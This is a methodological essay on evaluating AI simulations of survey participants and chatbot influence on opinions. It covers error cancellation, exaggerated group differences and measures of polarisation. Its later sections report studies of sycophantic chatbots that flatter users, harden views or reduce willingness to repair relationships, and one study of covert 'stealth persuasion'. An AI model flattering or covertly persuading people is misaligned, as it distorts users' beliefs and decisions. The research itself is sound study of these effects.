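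In the mega-study, the model's item means had a correlation of 0.774 with the human item means, but the model explained only 4.4% of the variation in people's deviations from those means (a correlation of about 0.21). Even with the best possible rescaling, its predictions would reduce the typical error by only about 2% compared with predicting the item mean for everyone. Someone who saw only the item means might therefore overestimate how well the simulation worked.

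The 4.4% is small, but the model was using some information about the person. Ahn and colleagues ran the shuffling test on the mega-study 10,000 times, reassigning predictions among participants in the same study, and the highest de-meaned R² in any run was 0.036%. In the ANES data, nearly all of the information the model used about individuals concerned party and ideology. It explained about 19% of the variation in party identification and 21% in ideology, but only 0.05% in patriotism.

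The last two columns of the table compare each model with the *item-mean baseline*, which predicts that a person will give the average of other people's answers to the same item. Accuracy definitions differ between datasets, so only comparisons within a row are meaningful. The baseline was more accurate in all four datasets, by 1.1 to 2.9 points, even though it used no information about the person. A likely reason is that the models' own item means were somewhat wrong. In the mega-study they were off by 8.6 points on average, which would easily outweigh a small gain from knowing about the individual.

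One objection to this comparison is that the baseline needs human answers to the question that the model is supposed to answer without them. Mumin Jia and colleagues left such baselines out of their evaluation for this reason. The objection is right if we're choosing a method for a new question, because there is no item mean until people have answered it. It has less force when researchers have already collected the human answers and are using them to argue that a simulation captures individuals. A twin that does worse than the average of other people's answers gives little support to that claim, though it may be useful for other purposes.

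### Stable opinions and noise

Low individual agreement would be less of a criticism if people's deviations from the average were mostly random. Twin-2K-500 makes it possible to check, because participants answered some of the same questions twice, typically about four weeks apart. Ahn and colleagues used the repeated answers to split the variation in deviations into three parts:

100% = 6.4% person signal + 54.8% person-by-item signal + 38.8% noise

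The *person signal* is a stable tendency to answer higher or lower than others across all items. If Ana picks high numbers on almost every scale, that is person signal. The *person-by-item signal* is what remains stable about a person's answer to a particular item after removing this general tendency, such as Ana's unusually strong dislike of carbon taxes. The *noise* is whatever changed between the two occasions, which may include some real changes of mind. (A later section explains how to estimate such components.)

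A predictor that captured all the stable signal and none of the noise would have a de-meaned R² of 61.2%. GPT-4.1-mini reached 5.3%, about 9% of that maximum. It recovered about a third of the person signal but only about a tenth of the person-by-item signal, which is 8.5 times as large as the person signal. People's own earlier answers to the same questions recovered 58% of the person-by-item signal. A single earlier answer could not recover much more, because it contains noise too.

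More detailed personas helped only slightly. In the mega-study, GPT-4.1's de-meaned R² rose from 0.1% with no personal information to 2.2% with demographics and 4.4% with the full record. The newer GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro scored 2.2% and 2.8% with the full record. The records contained more information than the models extracted. Ridge regression, a standard statistical method, reached 9.0% in the mega-study and 15.4% in Twin-2K-500 from the same records, although it had the advantage of learning from other participants' answers to each question, which the language models never saw.

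Fine-tuning (training a model further on examples) produced the clearest case of better spread without better agreement with individuals. In the mega-study, fine-tuning GPT-4.1 on people's earlier survey answers raised the typical spread of its predictions from 63% to 93% of the human spread. But the person-by-item signal it recovered fell from 4.3 to 1.7 percentage points of the variation in deviations. In Twin-2K-500, fine-tuning GPT-4.1-mini cut this signal from 5.7 points to 0.5. The mega-study predictions had become more like the shuffled column in the carbon tax table, although their averages also got worse, with the correlation between item means falling from 0.77 to 0.59. A researcher who checked only the spread would have counted the fine-tuning as a success.

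### Exaggerated differences between groups

Simulations can also make groups look more different than they are. In *When Synthetic Users Fail*, Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) gave four models a person's demographics and asked how that person would answer survey questions. Ten questions came from the General Social Survey (GSS), a long-running US survey of social attitudes, and 16 from the World Values Survey, with respondents in 63 countries. The models were Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and two versions of Llama. They either gave one answer or estimated the probability of each possible answer.

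When the models estimated probabilities, their overall distributions were close to the human ones. On the US survey, the differences were between 0.011 and 0.023 on a scale from 0 (identical distributions) to 1. The differences were larger, from 0.056 to 0.090, when the models gave single answers. On the World Values Survey, the differences with probabilities were about 0.04, excluding the smallest model, whose output there was mostly invalid.

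The models did much worse on individuals. Chen and colleagues compared them with a lookup table, which gives the most common answer among real people with the same demographics. They built the table from half of the respondents and tested it on the other half. On the US survey, the table was right 58.9% of the time. The best language model only matched it, and a simple regression on the same demographics was right 62.2% of the time. On the World Values Survey, the models were 11 to 22 percentage points less accurate than the table. Giving partial credit for near misses did not change the result.

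The differences between groups were also far too large. Chen and colleagues measured the share of variation in answers that group membership explains, known as *eta-squared*:

eta-squared = variation between group averages ÷ total variation

Political views explain about 10% of the variation in real Americans' attitudes to gender roles, but 60% to 69% of the variation in the models' answers. For confidence in banks, they explain about 1.5% of the variation among real Americans and up to about 67% in the models' answers. The more capable Claude model exaggerated these links more than the smaller one did.

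Always giving the most common answer could produce much of this exaggeration. Suppose 55% of liberals and 45% of conservatives support a policy, and the two groups are the same size. Political views then explain 1% of the variation in answers. If a model gives every simulated person the most common answer in their group, all the liberals support the policy and all the conservatives oppose it, so political views explain 100% of it. The model also becomes slightly more accurate about individuals, because it is right 55% of the time. Asking for probabilities should help, since a model can then give a split of 55 to 45, but Chen and colleagues still found exaggerated differences with that method.

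Errors like these can mislead anyone who uses a simulation to decide which group to focus on. Chen and colleagues found that, with single answers from Sonnet 4.6, the typical gap between the most and least extreme groups on a question was 2.3 times the human gap on the US survey and 2.5 times on the World Values Survey. The model put the wrong group at the top in 50% and 72% of cases, respectively. Some of those mistakes would matter little, because real groups are often nearly tied, so the second-highest group would be almost as good a choice.

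Invented divisions between groups are more worrying. In 28% of the World Values Survey comparisons, real groups differed by at most 10 percentage points while the model's simulated groups differed by at least 25. For other models, the figure was up to 41%. On whether government should take more responsibility for providing for people, real respondents with different levels of education differed by less than 5 points, but simulated ones differed by 74. An evaluator who used simulated participants to find the users most easily influenced by a chatbot could likewise study the wrong people.

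Chen and colleagues tested only demographic personas, but detailed records may not solve the problem. In the mega-study, the answers of twins given the full record differed on average by 13% of the scale from those of twins given only demographics, and by 25% from the real people's answers. Part of the 25% gap is unavoidable because people's own answers change from one occasion to another. Still, the twins seem to have relied heavily on demographics. Scimex's *AI 'digital twins' are just 'funhouse mirrors'* describes this tendency as "answering as an average “woman” rather than an individual woman".

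### The case for simulated participants

The best evidence that a simulation can capture individuals comes from personas with a lot of relevant detail. For the revised version of *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) surveyed 1,052 US adults and had an AI interviewer talk to each of them for about two hours. Claude Opus 5.5 then predicted their answers to 150 General Social Survey questions the researchers had held back.

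Always giving the sample's most common answer was right 59.3% of the time. Opus 5.5 was right 60.4% of the time with demographics alone and 72.8% with the interview and survey answers together. Two weeks later, participants repeated 79.5% of their own answers. With the interview and survey answers, the model therefore closed about two-thirds of the gap between the 59.3% baseline and participants' own consistency, which it could not have done without telling people apart.

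Park and colleagues also compared each simulated person with a generic simulation that had no personal information. When given only demographics, the simulated person agreed with the generic one 75% of the time and with the real person 61% of the time. When given the interview and surveys, it agreed with the generic one 64% of the time and with the real person 73% of the time. The spread of answers also rose from 70% to 87% of the human spread, and the exaggerated link between ideology and other attitudes shrank by more than half.

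These results look very different from those of Ahn and colleagues. The newer model may be part of the reason, but the amount of detail about each person seems to matter more. Qwen3.5-27B, a much smaller open model, got 69.0% with the interview and surveys, well above Opus 5.5 with only demographics. The detail was also relevant to the questions. Park and colleagues had removed questions that overlapped too closely with the interviews, but the interviews still contained the answer to about one question in ten, and some basis for inferring the answer to another four in ten.

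Ahn and colleagues found a similar pattern in Twin-2K-500. The person-by-item signal that the model recovered accounted for 13.4% of the variation in deviations on ten questions about people's own support for policies, but only 0.4% on 29 questions unrelated to the policy task. Both sets contained substantial stable signal (55.7% and 49.7%), so noise alone does not explain the gap. The records may have had little bearing on the unrelated questions, or the model may have failed to use the relevant information in them.

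Relevant detail about a person does not always improve predictions. Park and colleagues' participants also played economic games for real money, such as deciding how much to share with a stranger. Adding the interviews and surveys did not make predictions of their choices in these games more accurate. The average error was 0.29 on a scale from 0 to 1, against 0.28 for predicting the sample mean for everyone. What people say about their lives may not help much in predicting what they do when money is at stake. Researchers also have to find and interview the people first, which cost $60 per person in this study.

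Many uses of simulated participants don't require matching individuals' answers. A company that wants to know which of three brands will sell best only needs to predict each brand's share correctly. *Beyond Averages* (Moon, Kim and colleagues, 2026) simulated a 2010 Korean experiment in which shoppers chose between instant noodle brands under 12 promotions. The data had never been public, so the models had probably not seen the results in training. The best model's brand shares were off by an average of 5.5 percentage points. Predicting the same overall shares for every promotion would have been off by 18 points.

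The same approach failed when the question was how many packs people would buy. Several models came fairly close to the average number, but none reproduced the distribution as well as a baseline that used the pooled human answers for every promotion. The best model's distributions were more than twice as far from the human ones as the baseline was. A forecast of average demand might have been usable, but a forecast of how many customers buy in bulk would not have been.

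Simulated averages can also be useful for choosing between survey questions or planning a study before paying for human participants. (Predicting how an experiment will *change* people's answers is harder, because simulations often exaggerate the effects.) In the mega-study, the twins' average answer was typically 0.35 standard deviations away from the human average, which Peng and colleagues calculate is about as accurate as asking ten randomly chosen people. That may be enough for an early guess. Unlike a larger human survey, a larger simulation would not be much more accurate, because most of its error comes from the model.

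## Measured change: how errors in opposite directions cancel

Anyone who uses simulated participants to study AI influence needs them to predict how people's answers change, which is a different test from predicting the answers themselves. Most people's answers change little in one conversation, so a simulation that repeated everyone's earlier answers could come close to their later ones without predicting any change.

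Pohl, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments*, tested whether six models could predict changes of mind. They asked 391 people in the UK to rate their agreement, on a five-point scale, with statements about universal basic income, penalty shootouts in football, and weight-loss drugs such as Ozempic. On each topic, people read three Reddit comments, then rated the statement again. For each person, the models received the first rating, the person's familiarity with the topic, demographics and personality scores, and the same comments, then predicted the second rating.

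Because the person and the simulation start from the same first rating, an error in the second rating is also an error in the change:

predicted rating − real rating = predicted change − real change

### What a test on the average error can detect

The average of these errors over all the pairs is the *mean paired difference*. Pohl and colleagues use a permutation test to check whether chance could explain it. If a simulation were interchangeable with the person, swapping their two ratings would only reverse the sign of the error. So they reverse signs at random many times and count how often the average is at least as far from zero as the observed one. If this rarely happens, they conclude that the model is biased in one direction.

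A model with large errors can pass this test if its errors balance out. Here are two invented models and four invented people:

| | Real change | Model X's prediction | Model X's error | Model Y's prediction | Model Y's error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person 1 | 0 | +1 | +1 | 0 | 0 |
| Person 2 | 0 | −1 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| Person 3 | +2 | +1 | −1 | +2 | 0 |
| Person 4 | −2 | −1 | +1 | −1 | +1 |
| Mean | 0 | 0 | 0 | +0.25 | +0.25 |
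| Mean absolute error | | | 1 | | 0.25 |

In a study of a thousand people who followed this pattern, the test would reject model Y, which is wrong about one person in four, but not model X, which is wrong about everybody.

The *mean absolute error* ignores the signs, but it needs a baseline. Predicting that nobody changes would also give a mean absolute error of 1 in this example, so model X is no better than that. The relationship between bias and the size of the errors is easiest to see with squares:

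average squared error = (average error)² + variance of the errors

A test on the mean paired difference concerns only the first term on the right.

### Predicting who changes their mind

In Pohl and colleagues' results, GPT-5-Mini had the smallest mean paired difference of the six models, at 0.011 of a point (p = 0.75). Its mean absolute error was 0.82 of a point, so its mean squared error was at least 0.82², and bias accounts for less than 0.02% of that. Some of the rest surely comes from people's own inconsistency, which no model could predict, but the small mean difference is almost no evidence of how well GPT-5-Mini predicted individuals.

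Only Llama 3.3 was significantly biased after a correction for six tests. In the July version of the paper, Pohl and colleagues called the other models' updates "faithful" to the human data. In the November revision, they describe them as having no systematic directional bias, which is all the test can support.

The two measures can also rank models differently. Pohl and colleagues ran further tests on two families of open models, Qwen3.5 and Gemma 4. In the Qwen family, the test detected bias in the largest model (122 billion parameters) but not in the smallest (0.8 billion). But mean absolute error generally fell as models got larger, and was lowest, at 0.69, for the 31-billion-parameter Gemma model. A researcher who chose a model by its mean difference could easily pick one that is worse at predicting individuals.

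Some of the cancellation happened between versions of the same question. Half the participants saw each statement in a negated form, and the researchers reversed those answers to make them comparable. On basic income, people's ratings changed by an average of −0.43 with one wording and −0.36 with the other. Gemini 3 Flash predicted −0.54 and about −0.05, overstating the fall by 0.11 with the first wording and understating it by 0.31 with the second, so averaging the two hides part of the error. Claude Opus 4.6 erred in the same directions, predicting −0.50 and −0.13. Errors on different topics and different sets of comments also partly offset each other.

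Many people kept their first rating. The models changed theirs more often, but tended to move less than the people who did change, like model X in the table. The models also did poorly at identifying which comments persuaded people. Pohl and colleagues compared each model's ranking of the three comments with the matched person's ranking and found average correlations between −0.04 and 0.02.

When the models also had to guess the first rating, all six were significantly biased (p < 0.0001). This result combines errors in the first rating with errors in the predicted change, so a final rating can be wrong even if the predicted change is right. It still matters for simulated debates with many rounds, because each round starts from the ratings the model produced in the previous one.

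Errors can cancel in yes-or-no judgements too. Chen, Chen and Li (2026), in *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?*, used a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and publicly mark any reply that changes their mind. They took 3,016 pairs of replies, each with one successful and one unsuccessful reply, so the true success rate was 50%. They then asked eight models to play the original poster and judge each reply separately.

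| Model | Successful replies it rejected | Unsuccessful replies it accepted | Success rate it predicted | Wrong judgements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 21.7% | 21.8% | 50.1% | 43.5% |
| GLM-4.7 | 30.9% | 13.4% | 32.5% | 44.3% |

MiniMax's predicted success rate was almost exactly right and GLM's was 17.5 percentage points too low, yet the two models got about the same share of their judgements wrong. GPT-5.5, the best of the eight models, got 41.1% wrong, compared with the 50% expected from random guessing.

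### Agreement on results that are not significant

Researchers can look for agreement beyond the overall average by checking whether a treatment affects the same kinds of people in the simulation as in the human experiment. Zhu, Hu and colleagues (2026) did this for three foreign-policy experiments in *Using Language Models to Predict Group Experiment Results*. In one, people choose between responses to an epidemic, and the treatment describes the outcomes as lives lost instead of lives saved. The researchers gave GPT-4o a detailed persona for each participant, then tested whether each treatment's effect varied with traits such as demographics, attitudes and personality.

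This produced 108 combinations of treatment and trait. Zhu and colleagues classified each one as significantly positive, significantly negative or not significant, in the human data and again in the simulated data. The classifications matched in 91 cases, or 84.3%, which sounds like strong agreement. But all 91 matches were cases where neither result was significant:

| | Significant in humans | Not significant in humans |
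|---|---|---|
| **Significant in the simulation** | 0 | 11 |
| **Not significant in the simulation** | 6 | 91 |

A simulation that never found any differences between people would have matched in 102 cases, or 94.4%. Most results in both sets are non-significant, so we'd expect about 92 shared non-significant results (102 × 97 ÷ 108) even if the two sets were unrelated. The observed 91 is no better than chance.

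There may also have been few real differences between groups to find. With 108 tests at the 5% level, about five would come out significant by chance, and the human data produced six. Only 760 people took part in the individual version of the experiments, which is few for detecting such differences. So the check does not show that GPT-4o gets these differences wrong, either. Zhu and colleagues conclude that it does not support the idea that the simulation can recover them.

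Other studies suggest that simulations are worse at predicting how effects vary than at predicting average effects. *LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method* (2025) describes a large test in which GPT-4's predictions correlated strongly with average effects but only weakly with how effects varied by traits such as gender and ethnicity. *The AI interviewer* cites a replication of 154 psychology experiments in which GPT-4 reproduced 76% of main effects but 47% of interactions, where one factor changes the effect of another.

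### Realistic answers with inaccurate effects

Researchers often check a simulation by how closely its answers resemble human answers, because they can do this before anyone has run the experiment. Does a simulation with more realistic answers also give more accurate effects? There is a mathematical reason to doubt it. An effect is a difference between two groups, so

error in the effect = average error with the treatment − average error without it

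If a model rates belief in climate change 10 points too high in both groups, the errors cancel when the groups are compared, and the estimated effect is exactly right. If its ratings are 3 points too high in one group and 3 points too low in the other, they are more accurate, but the estimated effect is wrong by 6 points. The cancellation in the first case is helpful if the researcher only wants the effect.

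In *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects*, Li and Ji (2026) measured both kinds of error in the same simulations. Their main data came from an experiment that tested 11 ways of encouraging concern about climate change on 59,508 people in 62 countries. GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and Claude 3 Haiku predicted each person's climate beliefs, support for climate policies, and effort on a task that planted real trees, all on a scale from 0 to 100.

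| | Average error in a person's answer | Average error in an effect |
|---|---|---|
| Three language models | 24.3 to 26.1 | 8.7 to 9.4 |
| Two regression methods | 23.0 and 23.7 | 4.3 to 4.4 |

The language models were nearly as good as the regressions at predicting answers, but their errors in the effects were about twice as large. The human effects are themselves noisy, since there were only about 80 people per treatment in each country on average. But that noise affects both rows, so it can't explain the gap. (The regressions did have the advantage of learning from human answers in this experiment.)

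Li and Ji then chose prompts by comparing predictions with answers from people in the control group, as a researcher without experimental results would have to. The prompt that produced the most realistic answers included real answers from six similar people, but it increased the error in the predicted effects in 8 of 9 combinations of model and outcome. For Claude's predictions of the tree-planting task, the error rose from 8.4 to 44.2 points. A prompt that asked the model to reason through a psychological theory of environmental behaviour reduced the error in 8 of the 9 combinations, but a researcher looking only at realism would not consistently have chosen it. Across countries, the correlation between the error in control-group answers and the error in effects was 0.10.

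One explanation Li and Ji offer is that the models infer actions too directly from attitudes. In the human data, the correlation between beliefs and tree planting was 0.11. In GPT-4o-mini's answers, it was 0.39 with the basic prompt and 0.49 with the six examples. This can't fully explain the errors, because the correlation was highest, at 0.75, with the theory-based prompt, which gave the most accurate effects. The three models were small and, by late 2026, old. All the experiments concerned climate change, although the pattern held in two more datasets with 20,785 people. Newer models may have smaller errors, but a researcher would still have to check the effects directly.

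### Stable accuracy and unstable answers

Opposite changes can cancel even when no human participants are involved. In *The Illusion of Robustness*, Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026) put thousands of meaningless made-up words in front of ordinary test questions. GPT-4.1's accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test covering many subjects, was 78.0% both with and without the added words. But with them, the model did better on some questions and worse on others.

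To measure this, Zhang and colleagues asked each question 20 times without the extra text and 20 times with it, using ten different passages. For each question, they subtracted the share of correct answers without the text from the share with it. *Instability* is the average size of this change, ignoring its sign, and *worst-tail degradation* is the average fall among the 10% of questions where accuracy fell most. For GPT-4.1 on MMLU-Pro, instability was 4.3 percentage points and worst-tail degradation was 19.7. Mistral Large 3 did worst on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, where its accuracy fell by 3 points overall but by 53.2 points on the worst-affected tenth of questions.

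Random variation alone would produce positive numbers on both measures, because a model that answers the same question in two batches of 20 will seldom get exactly the same score both times. Zhang and colleagues estimated how large the measures would be if the extra text had no effect, by repeatedly drawing two sets of answers from those given without it. They subtracted this estimate to get the figures above. Studies that report absolute changes in people's opinions need a similar correction.

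The affected questions differed from model to model. On MMLU-Pro, the average correlation between two models' changes was 0.00, so an evaluator could not fix the problem by removing a few bad questions. Letting models reason before answering helped more. It cut GPT-4.1's instability on MMLU-Pro to 1.3 points and its worst-tail degradation to 6.4.

### Predicting the direction of an effect

Despite these errors, simulations are often right about whether a treatment raises or lowers the average answer. In Zhu and colleagues' study, the simulated results matched the human ones in all three experiments when people decided alone, with two significant positive effects and one non-significant effect. When participants discussed the decision in groups, the simulated and human effects went in the same direction in five of six comparisons. With so few comparisons, coin tosses would do at least that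 well about 11% of the time.

Much larger studies found similar results. *Large language models can predict results of social science experiments* (Ashokkumar, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) covers 70 US survey experiments with 469 effects and 119,330 participants. GPT-4 simulated the participants' answers, and the effects calculated from those answers correlated strongly with the real ones and were about as accurate as pooled human forecasts. An earlier version with slightly different data, *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models* (Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues), reports a correlation of 0.85. The correlation remained high for studies still unpublished when GPT-4's training data ended, so the model was not just recalling results.

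Despite the high correlation, GPT-4 consistently overestimated the effect sizes. Its correlations were also lower in a second collection of 15 "megastudies", which test many treatments at once, although pooled expert forecasts did no better. In *Predicting Field Experiments with Large Language Models*, Chen, Hu and Lu (2025) tested predictions about behaviour outside surveys. Their system correctly predicted 78% of the results from 276 field experiments in economics, but it was less accurate on experiments about ethnicity, social norms and ethical dilemmas.

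A model can predict average effects well despite large errors about individuals, because errors unrelated to the treatment mostly cancel in a large sample. A campaign with twenty possible messages and the budget to test five could reasonably use a simulation to choose the five. But it could not use the same predictions to identify and avoid the voters on whom a message would backfire.

Simulated answers add less once researchers have human data. Zhu and colleagues combined the two, using the human answers to correct the simulation's bias. With a quarter of the human data, the average error in the estimated effects was 0.085 for the best combination and 0.086 for the human answers alone. They also tried human samples with too many people of one kind, where one might expect a simulation to help most. Adding the simulated answers made the estimate more accurate in 40.7% of 120,000 trials but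 increased the average error.

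## The direction of influence when people start from opposite views

Real changes in people's opinions can cancel out in an average, just as a simulation's errors can. For example, a chatbot might agree with whatever its users already think about gun control, leaving both supporters and opponents more convinced. Whether an evaluation detects this depends on which direction the researchers count as positive, which they have to choose before calculating an average.

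### Choosing a direction

The simplest choice is to count movement towards a fixed end of the scale, such as more support for gun control. This average shows whether total support would change. To test whether an AI can persuade people, researchers would instead count movement towards the side the AI argued for. To test whether it entrenches existing views, they would count movement towards the side each person initially favoured.

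Suppose 1,000 people discuss gun control with an AI. Half initially lean towards supporting gun control and half lean against it, and the AI moves everyone 0.2 standard deviations further in the direction they already lean. The mean shift is zero if movement towards support always counts as positive, but 0.2 if movement in the direction each person first leaned counts as positive. The gap between the two groups' averages grows by 0.4 because they move in opposite directions.

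When shifts are measured towards the side the AI argued for, the result depends on which side it took with each person. The shift is 0.2 if the AI agreed with everyone, −0.2 if it argued against everyone and they became more committed to their original views, and zero if it argued for gun control with everyone.

Other patterns of influence show up in different measures (all figures are in standard deviations, and half the people lean each way):

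| What the AI does | Supporters' shift | Opponents' shift | Average, fixed direction | Average, towards first leaning | Change in the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pushes everyone further out | +0.2 | −0.2 | 0 | +0.2 | +0.4 |
| Pulls everyone inwards | −0.2 | +0.2 | 0 | −0.2 | −0.4 |
| Pushes everyone towards support | +0.2 | +0.2 | +0.2 | 0 | 0 |
| Moves only the supporters | +0.4 | 0 | +0.2 | +0.2 | +0.4 |

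An average signed by first leaning has its own blind spot, which is that it misses an AI that pushes everybody the same way. The gap misses this too. If *p* is the share of supporters, and we count both camps' shifts as positive when they go towards support, then

average, fixed direction = *p* × supporters' shift + (1 − *p*) × opponents' shift

average, towards first leaning = *p* × supporters' shift − (1 − *p*) × opponents' shift

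change in the gap = supporters' shift − opponents' shift

The gap is the only measure that does not depend on *p*. If 700 of the 1,000 people had been supporters, the same outward push would have raised average support by 0.08. A researcher who happened to recruit more supporters might conclude that the AI favours gun control. Reporting each camp's shift separately avoids this problem, because readers who also know each camp's size can work out the other measures.

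Researchers need to record people's leanings before anyone talks to the AI, because the AI could change who counts as a supporter. They also need a control group that doesn't talk to the AI. People seldom give the same answer twice, so those who happened to answer high the first time will tend to answer lower the second time, and vice versa. This moves the two camps' average answers closer together even without an AI. The same shift happens in the control group, so comparing against that group removes it.

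### Sycophantic advice and the gap between camps

*Sycophancy* is the tendency of chatbots to agree with their users and flatter them. Many people fear that it pushes users further in the direction they already lean. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) tested this with about 1,500 US adults and 30 decisions from earlier economics research. Some decisions had a correct answer, such as estimating a tax bill, while others were a matter of preference, such as how much of $3 to share with a stranger.

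Each person made ten of the decisions. After reading about each one, they said which way they were leaning, for example towards sending "little or nothing" or "a substantial amount". The researchers then randomly assigned them to decide without an AI, to talk to an ordinary chatbot for a few minutes first, or to talk to one that had an extra instruction to help them feel confident in their leaning. The user's opening message normally told the chatbot which way they were leaning. Everyone experienced all three conditions across the ten decisions.

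The ordinary chatbot was sycophantic. On average, 62% of the considerations it raised supported the user's leaning. But it narrowed the gap between the camps, which Conlon and Schwardmann estimate with the regression

choice = α + β₀ × LeanUp + β₁ × AI × LeanUp + β₂ × AI × LeanDown + error

LeanUp and LeanDown are 1 for people who leaned that way and 0 for everyone else, and AI is 1 for people who talked to the chatbot. So β₁ is the chatbot's average effect on people leaning up, β₂ is its average effect on people leaning down, and β₁ − β₂ is the change in the gap between the two groups. This difference is positive if their choices diverged and negative if they converged.

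People leaning up chose 0.113 standard deviations lower after talking to the ordinary chatbot, and people leaning down chose 0.103 higher. This narrowed the gap between the two groups by 0.216, or about a fifth of what it was without AI. In most of the decisions, roughly half the participants leaned each way. With an exactly even split, the average choice would have changed by only −0.005, and someone looking only at that average would have concluded that the chatbot had no effect.

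Conlon and Schwardmann also estimated the change in the gap for each of the 30 decisions, and 25 of the estimates were negative. Choices converged at the 10% significance level in ten decisions and diverged in one, which was how much people would pay for two bags of coffee (p = 0.054). Each decision had only about 170 people per condition, so a real effect could miss significance. If the true effect were the same in all 30 decisions and the estimates were equally noisy, we would expect about 26 negative estimates and eight or nine significant ones. The results are therefore compatible with a similar effect in every decision, but they don't rule out moderate differences between decisions. They also don't rule out that some people in each camp became more extreme, because −0.113 and 0.103 are averages.

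Few experts expected this. Of 249 researchers in economics, psychology, computer science and related fields, 82.3% predicted that a sycophantic chatbot would make choices diverge. They had just been asked about sycophancy, which may have made them more likely to predict harm.

With the extra instruction, 77% of the chatbot's considerations supported the user's leaning. The extra sycophancy pushed people apart by about 0.18 standard deviations compared with the ordinary chatbot, which cancelled most of the convergence but did not make choices diverge overall. The gap changed by −0.033 compared with no AI, which chance could easily explain.

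### Why the choices converged

Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that the chatbot's advice contains useful information and that users correct for its flattery. Suppose a chatbot's information points to an answer of 50, but it shifts its advice 10 points towards the answer each user seems to want. It suggests 60 to someone who favours a higher number and 40 to someone who favours a lower one. If both users expect the flattery and correct for it, they both arrive at 50, and so move towards each other. If the chatbot shifts its advice by 20 points and users still correct for only 10, they end up at 60 and 40 instead, so they converge less.

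Some of the evidence fits this account. For decisions with a correct answer, talking to the ordinary chatbot improved people's accuracy by 0.12 standard deviations. Choices converged more among people who use AI at least weekly, who may be better at recognising flattery. They also converged more when the chatbot gave more facts, but this is only a correlation, and people who were already open to changing their minds may have asked for more facts.

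The gap could also have shrunk because the conversations made people's choices more random, with some people picking an answer without regard to their leaning. The improvement in accuracy counts against this explanation. Conlon and Schwardmann also found no link between convergence and how close people's choices were to the ends of the scale, once they left out the three decisions with only two options. They did find some sign of the problem in those three decisions. When they replaced the choices in them with people's certainty about which option was better, there was still convergence, but the overall estimate fell by about a third, from 0.207 to 0.134 (both figures adjust for differences between people and between decisions).

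### Sycophancy on political topics

Rathje and colleagues found that sycophancy made political views more extreme. Their paper, *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (2025), reports three experiments with 3,285 people. In the first, 1,083 Americans rated how strongly they agreed with gun control and how certain they were, before and after a short chat with GPT-4o (Hedrih, 2026, *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"*). Depending on the group, the chatbot was told to validate their view, told to question it, or given no special instruction. A control group talked with it about cats and dogs. The second experiment covered abortion, immigration and healthcare.

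*What Research Says About 'AI Sycophancy'* (Iyer, 2025) reports that the validating chatbot raised the extremity of people's attitudes by 2.68 percentage points and their certainty by 4.04. The questioning chatbot lowered extremity by 2.28 points compared with the control group. GPT-4o without special instructions had no significant effect on extremity, although the researchers had expected one.

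The results of the two sets of experiments differ less than their conclusions suggest. In both, an ordinary chatbot did not make people's views more extreme, and a chatbot instructed to agree left people with more extreme views than an ordinary one did. Both also suggest that the facts a chatbot presents influence people more than its flattery does. In the third political experiment, validating chatbots made people more extreme than questioning chatbots did only when the chatbots supplied facts, which suggests that a one-sided choice of facts was responsible.

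The two studies' results do differ for chatbots instructed to agree. Compared with having no relevant conversation, talking to such a chatbot made political attitudes more extreme in one study but had almost no effect on the gap in economic choices in the other. The difference in topics may explain this. Few people have firm views on how much water a farmer in a game should save for next season, so a chatbot can easily tell them something new. Most Americans have already heard the main arguments about gun control, and their view may be part of their identity. Conlon and Schwardmann accept that sycophancy may do more to confirm people's choices on such topics. The teams also worded their instructions differently, and one measured decisions (most with money at stake) while the other measured stated attitudes.

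A change in extremity also differs from a change in the gap. Researchers usually measure extremity as distance from the midpoint of the scale. Suppose one person moves from 60 to 30 on a 100-point scale and another moves from 40 to 70. Both are now 20 points from the midpoint instead of 10, so they have become more extreme, but each has moved past the other's original position. Measures of extremity also have a ceiling. A person who starts at 95 can move at most 5 points further out but much further in, so a study of people with strong views may understate how much an AI would entrench them.

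The choice of comparison can matter as much as the choice of direction. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) had 800 people discuss a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that either took their side or did not. Compared with the other group, people whose chatbot took their side rated themselves about 1 point more in the right on a seven-point scale and about half a point less willing to repair the relationship. Because everyone had a different conflict, the only sensible direction to measure is towards each person's own side.

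But everyone talked to an AI, so we can't tell whether the agreeable chatbot hardened people's views or the other one softened them. For example, in the economic choices, comparing only the two chatbots would have suggested that the more sycophantic one widened the gap by 0.18 standard deviations, even though neither widened it compared with no AI.

The side someone argues can also be a poor guide to which way their views will move. In *Divergent Paths to Depolarization* (2026), participants argued either for or against their own position in a dialogue with an AI. The researchers counted movement towards the side opposite a person's original view as depolarisation. People who argued for their own view moved further towards the other side than those who argued against it (p = 0.021), although the difference was only 0.20 standard deviations. If the researchers had instead measured movement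 towards the side each person argued, the same softening of views would have been negative for people who argued for their own view and positive for those who argued against it.

### An AI that argues against everyone

In the basic income experiment, Velez and colleagues needed a signed measure because their chatbot argued against each person's existing view. (For people who started neutral, they chose the side at random.)

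An unsigned average, which measures only support for basic income, would have combined rises among opponents with falls among supporters. Its value depends on the size of the two camps. If we ignore people who started neutral, the published effects fit a sample in which about two-thirds were supporters. The last two rows of this table are calculations from the published effects, using that assumption for the unsigned average:

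| Effect, in standard deviations | Eight weeks of stealth persuasion | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Opponents, towards the chatbot's side | 0.057 | 0.22 |
| Supporters, towards the chatbot's side | 0.022 | 0.42 |
| Signed average | 0.034 | 0.36 |
| Unsigned average (change in support) | about 0.00 | about −0.21 |
| Change in the gap between camps | −0.08 | −0.64 |

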